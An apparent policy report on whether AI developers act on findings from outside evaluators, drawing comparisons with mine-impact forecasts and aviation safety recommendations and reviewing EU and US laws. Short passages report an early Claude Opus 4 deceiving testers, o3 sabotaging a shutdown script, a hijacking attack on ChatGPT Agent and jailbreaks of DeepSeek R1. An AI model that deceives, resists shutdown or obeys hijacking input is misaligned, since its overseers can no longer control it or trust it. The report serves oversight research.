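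A company that expects that it must answer a rival study may improve or drop a project before a decision is due, just as an AI developer may when it expects outside review. Better reasons from officials also have some value in themselves, because voters and later courts can see what harm the officials knowingly accepted.

The critics' timing matters because officials become less willing to reopen a question as approval gets closer. In September 2015 the Squamish Nation proposed its own process for examining the pipeline's effects. Canada replied that the board should have received the results of any such review before its evidence deadline that May. Coldwater learned that it could ask for a new route after approval, but the government's adviser knew of no pipeline that had ever moved outside its approved corridor. An early study can still fail, as the Tsleil-Waututh's did, even though they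 finished it a year and a half before the first approval.

Outside reviews of AI models often come too late by this standard. METR's review of the risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, for example, came weeks after the model's release, so it could not affect the decision to release it. A developer that had to answer critics before release would first need to show them a draft of its risk report. A 45-day comment period would be hard to fit between models that are only months apart, but a few named assessors could review a draft in two weeks. The developer would then publish its replies with the model.

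### Checking the forecasts afterwards

Even a carefully reasoned forecast can be wrong, but for decades American agencies rarely checked theirs against what happened. Kuipers, Maest and colleagues (2006) did so for metal mines in *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines*. They wrote in the preface, 36 years after the act was signed, that they knew of no earlier systematic comparison in the United States or elsewhere.

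Maest, Kuipers and colleagues started with 183 major mines that had operated since 1975, of which 137 were subject to the National Environmental Policy Act (*Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hard Rock Mines*). They reviewed the impact statements for 70 mines and compared the predictions with actual water quality at 24 (*Predicted Versus Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mine Sites*).

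Earthworks' *Predicting Water Quality Problems at Hardrock Mines*, a summary for lay readers, reports that problems were worse than predicted at the vast majority of mines. Mines close to water did especially badly if their rock was also prone to release acid or other contaminants. Earthworks adds that agencies and companies did not compare their predictions with the results or adjust their models for past failures.

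Kuipers, Maest and colleagues (2008) disclosed in a conference presentation that Earthworks, which campaigns against pollution from mining, also paid for the research, with a grant from the Wilburforce Foundation. Earthworks published a list of independent reviewers, which helps, but a mining company could still object to the selection. The researchers could compare forecasts with results only where someone had measured the water, and regulators may demand more measurements at mines that already have problems. The failure rate among the 24 mines therefore can't be applied to the whole industry. But even if only 13 of the 24 did worse than predicted and the forecasts for the other 46 mines were all correct, nearly one in five of the 70 forecasts would have been too optimistic.

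If the forecasters' errors came only from poor data, about as many mines should have turned out cleaner than predicted as dirtier. A record skewed towards dirtier mines suggests that the methods favoured approval, or that forecasters trusted too much in pollution controls that later failed. Either fault is hard to prove from a single impact statement, where each assumption may look reasonable.

An agency could use such a record to correct its next forecast, and opponents of a new mine could cite it in their comments. The agency would then have to explain why this mine would do better than earlier ones. Outsiders could keep a similar record for developers' risk reports if the reports included checkable predictions, such as how often a safeguard will fail.

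## What AI companies and governments did with outside findings

American agencies long had to answer serious critics before approving a project, but AI developers have no similar general duty. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler (Belfer Center, 18 November 2026), examines how often companies have publicly acted on outside findings. The researchers saw no adequate response to most of the serious findings.

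### From 449 reports to 25 responses

The researchers collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 distinct findings. Many gave companies nothing to fix because they were reassuring or concerned no particular model. The researchers kept 211 adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a credible safety hazard. Of these, 179 also met the researchers' predefined criteria for significant risk.

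A company's response to a finding counted if the company had publicly described a specific and proportionate remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly credited the finding. Of the 179 findings, only 25 had such a response and 154 (86%) did not.

The researchers used the developers' own published safety frameworks to decide what counts as a hazard, which makes it hard for a company to dismiss the findings as irrelevant. It also means the count probably leaves out many harms the frameworks seldom cover, such as the errors on darker-skinned women's faces that Gender Shades exposed.

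Governments and other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%. Only one case involved binding action, and the study's abstract does not name that case. Binding action is hard to trace to a particular finding, as with the European Union's ban on nudification apps.

These rates are low but not unusual. Krommendijk found that the great majority of UN committee recommendations had no effect, even in three well-governed countries. His test was stricter in one way, because he asked whether the recommendation had caused the change, while the Belfer Center researchers accepted a company's own statement that it had.

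### How much the 86% proves

Companies sometimes fix a problem without announcing it, and may do so because they worry that describing it would help attackers or that crediting an outsider would amount to admitting fault. The public learned from METR, for example, that Anthropic had fixed some of the weaknesses David Rein found in its internal monitoring. A fix that only the evaluator reports does not meet the study's definition. Neither do Anthropic's revisions to its risk reports after METR's reviews, because they changed the text and not a safeguard.

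However, unannounced repairs would have to be very common to reverse the result. To have fixed half of the 179 problems, companies would have had to make about 90 repairs and leave 65 of them unannounced or uncredited. That is possible for weaknesses that evaluators reported privately, but less likely for flaws already in the news, because the company then has a strong reason to publicize the repair.

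Deciding which findings are "significant" also involves judgement. If a stricter reader accepted only 100 of the 179, including all 25 with a qualifying response, three quarters of those 100 would still lack one. How a reader interprets "proportionate" could matter more, because a more lenient reader might count some partial measures that the researchers rejected.

Some companies also had little time to respond. One evaluator gave the developer only about three months before publishing its study in August 2026. A developer may also see no point in fixing a model it is about to retire.

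A company can also have a good reason not to act on an outside finding. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, with a prompt that imitated a user's question. Such a test may reveal little about how a model behaves when it works for hours with tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) agrees that it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. But a developer that thinks a test is invalid could publish its reasons so that readers can judge them.

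OpenAI has also described broader benefits of outside testing. It invites outsiders to test dangerous abilities, review its methods and try its models on real expert tasks, and says this helps validate its safety claims and guard against blind spots. A test that confirms a claim is useful even if it leads to no repair, but the 86% figure was not meant to measure that benefit. Both of OpenAI's accounts predate the study, so neither is a response to its numbers.

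A count of repairs can also be too high, because an announced repair may not work. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly run the tests it needed "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration". OpenAI had responded, but the public had only the company's assurance that the response was enough.

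The 86% is therefore better evidence about what the public can confirm than about what companies do. The researchers likewise conclude only that there is little public evidence of developers consistently responding in a way that others can attribute and verify.

### Why some findings get a response

In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a web browser for its user, and found two new security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of the report, and it credited the center.

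In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card. The company attributed the deception largely to the early model's tendency to follow harmful instructions, and said it had mostly corrected this before release.

Other findings seem to have had no such result. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania used an automated jailbreaking method to try 50 harmful requests on R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and all 50 succeeded. DeepSeek did not answer questions from the magazine Wired about the model's safety, and does not appear to have announced a fix in response to the test.

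That May, Palisade Research, a non-profit, reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. It did so in 7 of 100 trials even with instructions to allow the shutdown. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a change in response to this finding either. Two researchers at Google DeepMind later argued that the instructions were ambiguous, and that the sabotage stopped once the researchers specified that the shutdown took priority over the task.

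The findings that got a response came from testers whom the company had invited and who could report privately before the findings became public. The flaws in ChatGPT Agent also had a definite cause that engineers could remove in a day. DeepSeek had no arrangement with its testers, and it had published R1's weights, the numbers that make up the model, so it could not fix copies already downloaded. The o3 finding concerned a disputed tendency that could not be fixed by correcting a single line of code.

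These four cases are not a random sample, so they can only suggest an explanation. If that explanation is right, the companies' record will look best on problems that are easy to fix. Apollo's advice is a partial exception because it concerned whether to release a model at all, but Anthropic was still training that model and lost little by following the advice.

### What the law requires

Several governments have passed laws on frontier AI since 2024. Most of these laws cover what developers must document or publish, and few give outside findings any legal effect.

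The European Union has the strongest powers. Developers that sign its code of practice agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is no more dangerous than one already assessed or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. Charnock and colleagues noted that it also leaves the evaluators' access undefined. The AI Act behind the code is binding, and it allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

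A scientific panel of independent experts can formally alert the Commission to a dangerous model. An outside evaluator could take its evidence to the panel, which could eventually lead to a binding order. But the Commission does not have to act on an alert, and the developer is not required to reply to the evaluator.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report on each new frontier model. The report must say how far outside evaluators were involved, but a developer may lawfully report that none were. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. Developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but critics who do so have no right to a decision. The law's effect depends heavily on how the state carries it out, and Ziosi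 and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect the state's choices to affect AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee those developers. It does not require an outside assessment.

According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo annual audits and publish a summary.

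Other states have focused first on the auditors. Kalkar and colleagues describe California's SB 813 as the first American framework for "independent verification organizations", which are licensed expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut has authorised a pilot with up to five verifiers, Virginia has asked a commission whether such verifiers would be useful, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence.

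In the table, "none described" means that the accounts by Kalkar and colleagues and by MINT Research mention no such duty.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Access for outsiders | Publication | Reply to a finding | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force; the code covers only companies that signed | Yes, for evaluators under the code and experts the Commission appoints | Summaries, where needed to manage the risk | To the Commission, not to critics | The Commission can require it |
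| California SB 53 | In force | No | The developer's own framework and reports | No | No, though the state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | The developer's own framework and reports | No | No general duty |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | Implied, for the auditor the developer hires | A summary of the audit | None described | None described |
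| California SB 813 | Passed; the state will designate verifiers | No, because using a verifier is voluntary | None described | None described | None described |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill | Implied, for a licensed verifier every six months | None described | None described | The verifier checks that the developer is reducing catastrophic risks |

The American laws are weakest on requiring developers to respond to outside findings. A developer in California can comply fully with SB 53 while ignoring every outside finding about its models, unless it has promised otherwise in its own framework.

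### Proposals from Congress and the companies

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would make assessments compulsory nationwide and have the Department of Commerce license the verifiers. A discussion draft from June, the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026", would instead give most of the licensing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that the government strengthen EO 14409, an executive order on evaluating frontier AI, so that officials rely on verifiable evidence rather than faith in institutions.

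The public seems to favour such rules. Kalkar and colleagues cite a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% of Americans supported compulsory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if AI development slowed. However, a poll question that mentions no drawback except delay is likely to attract support. The Trump administration does not share the industry's view of the risks, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*.

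Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER AI Act and that other company leaders have made their own proposals. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Dario Amodei has proposed embedded assessors. Elon Musk wants the leading American companies and three or four Chinese ones to test each other's models before release. Rivals have the skills to find faults and a commercial reason to report them, but they also have a reason to exaggerate, and each could expect the others to retaliate.

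As Rubio-Licht describes them, none of these ideas settles what happens after a bad result. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants measurement standards, a way to tell relevant outsiders about failed safety checks, a clear division of responsibilities and a duty to fix deficiencies.

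The order in which governments introduce these tools also matters. OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal law that includes third-party audits and would make access to government contracts depend on meeting requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the blueprint lists obligations that have to be introduced in sequence, without stating their prerequisites. For instance, a government can't sensibly refuse to buy models that fail an audit until somebody has decided what the audit must test and who is competent to perform it.

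### Disputes, deadlines and checks on repairs

A duty to repair needs a way to handle disagreement, since evaluators make mistakes. Kalkar and colleagues would give the company a right of reply and refer disputes to a panel. They would also limit each finding to a particular version and use of a system, and require a new review after an update. This restriction is sensible but makes repairs awkward, because a repaired model is a new version. Neither the old finding nor any old approval applies to it, so someone has to test it again.

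*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the steps in more detail for audits of research contributions inside AI companies. An audit can be in one of six states: pass, conditional pass, failure, unable to assess, appeal pending or remediation verified. Contributors or their managers can appeal a finding.

If the auditors give a conditional pass, they set a deadline for the repair and assign it to the manager responsible for the work. When the manager thinks the repair is complete, the auditors return to examine only that problem, and they lift the restrictions once they have verified the repair. Other findings that require a repair go to a senior executive, who is harder to ignore and has the budget to act.

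The category "unable to assess" would have suited the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. Without that category, an evaluator who lacks the time or access to reach a conclusion can appear to have found nothing wrong. The design's weakness is that it leaves escalation and the details of enforcement to the company's own safety framework, so a company could set itself generous deadlines.

Neither procedure helps if the company can choose a lenient assessor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. If the body also assigned evaluators to companies, the arrangement would resemble the reformed audits in Gujarat.

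### Ninety days to answer in American aviation

The Belfer Center researchers compare AI evaluators with established oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that AI needs formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. American aviation has versions of all five and divides them between two agencies.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and can demand records and testimony, so its access does not depend on the manufacturer's goodwill. It cannot order anyone to change an aircraft, but when it recommends a change to the Department of Transportation, the department must by law answer in writing within 90 days. The answer must say whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and give reasons for any refusal. The public can read both the recommendation and the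 answer.

The board then decides whether the answer is acceptable and tracks the recommendation until it closes the case. The Federal Aviation Administration, which is part of the department, can order airlines to make a repair and ground aircraft that do not comply. An investigator with no power over the industry can therefore get a public answer from an official who does.

The United States has no rule for AI evaluators comparable to the one in aviation. When METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI decided which questions it could ask, and no regulator had to respond to its findings. Without such a rule, the Belfer Center's researchers had to search for signs of a response, whereas someone studying aviation can look up each recommendation and read the reply, even if it is a refusal.

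The duty to answer does not make the government act quickly. In July 1996, vapour in a fuel tank on TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people aboard. That December, the board recommended that the aviation agency require changes to prevent such explosions. The agency issued its main rule on reducing flammable vapour in July 2008, after long arguments about cost and technology. An AI developer would replace its model many times in twelve years.

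Aviation also has advantages that AI lacks. A crash is undeniable, and investigators can usually agree on its cause. Many findings about AI concern harm that has not happened, so a developer can more plausibly reply that it never will.

### Cost, capture and protection for companies

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* finds that outside reviews can cost money, create security risks and damage a company's reputation, but that practices from other industries can reduce these problems. Cost is a weak objection to the Illinois law, because a $5 million audit would take 1% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a much smaller share for the largest developers. The objection would be stronger if a legislature extended the same duty to small firms.

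Security is a better reason for caution, but evaluators also have secrets to protect, because a developer that sees the test questions could train its model to pass. MINT Research describes a pilot in which, according to three Google DeepMind employees, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Arrangements like this could make compulsory access safer for evaluators, though they don't help with staff interviews or internal records.

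The industry could also capture its assessors. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and finds that 68% were internal. About 166 were external, many of them by the same few organisations, and developers fund some of the evaluators they rely on. A law that requires every developer to use this small group would increase the group's income without making it more independent.

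In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht warns that opponents of regulation will draw attention to the links between people who campaign for compulsory evaluations and the organisations that would be paid to perform them. He suggests that evaluators become more like ordinary commercial firms, and that government institutes and civil society groups with no stake in the business decide when to employ them. This would answer the political attack, but Gujarat's auditors were also ordinary commercial firms, so the arrangement would work only if the company being assessed did not choose or pay the evaluators.

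Legislation moves more slowly than AI development. Illinois passed its audit law in 2026, but the audits begin in 2028, and by then developers may be selling systems that the law's drafters did not anticipate. The FRONTIER AI Act's six-month cycle suits the industry better, but a company could still release and replace a model between assessments. Legislators can reduce the problem by writing the duties into law (to give access, publish, reply and repair) and letting a regulator update the tests. The regulator would need enough expertise to do so, and would become a target for lobbying.

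CDT warns that a badly designed system could also protect AI companies more than people. A company that has passed an audit can use it as evidence in court that it took reasonable care, even if the auditors checked only that its paperwork was in order. The 2025 version of the bill that became California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm. People injured by a certified model might then have been worse off than if nobody had assessed it.

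An audit is most likely to mislead when it checks a company against rules the company wrote. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that developers' safety frameworks are weakly enforceable and sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. A company can get a clean report by keeping every promise in a weak framework, and the public may take that to mean its models are safe.

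Insurers might have a financial reason to want stricter audits. Fortune (2026) published an argument for the FRONTIER AI Act that insurers cannot cover frontier AI today because they have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic risks. An insurer that relied on worthless audits would lose money, so it would want better ones and would charge a developer more until it fixed the problems they found. This could work for ordinary losses such as data breaches, but less well for the worst disasters, because an insurer limits what it will pay and has no more to lose beyond that limit than the company it insures.
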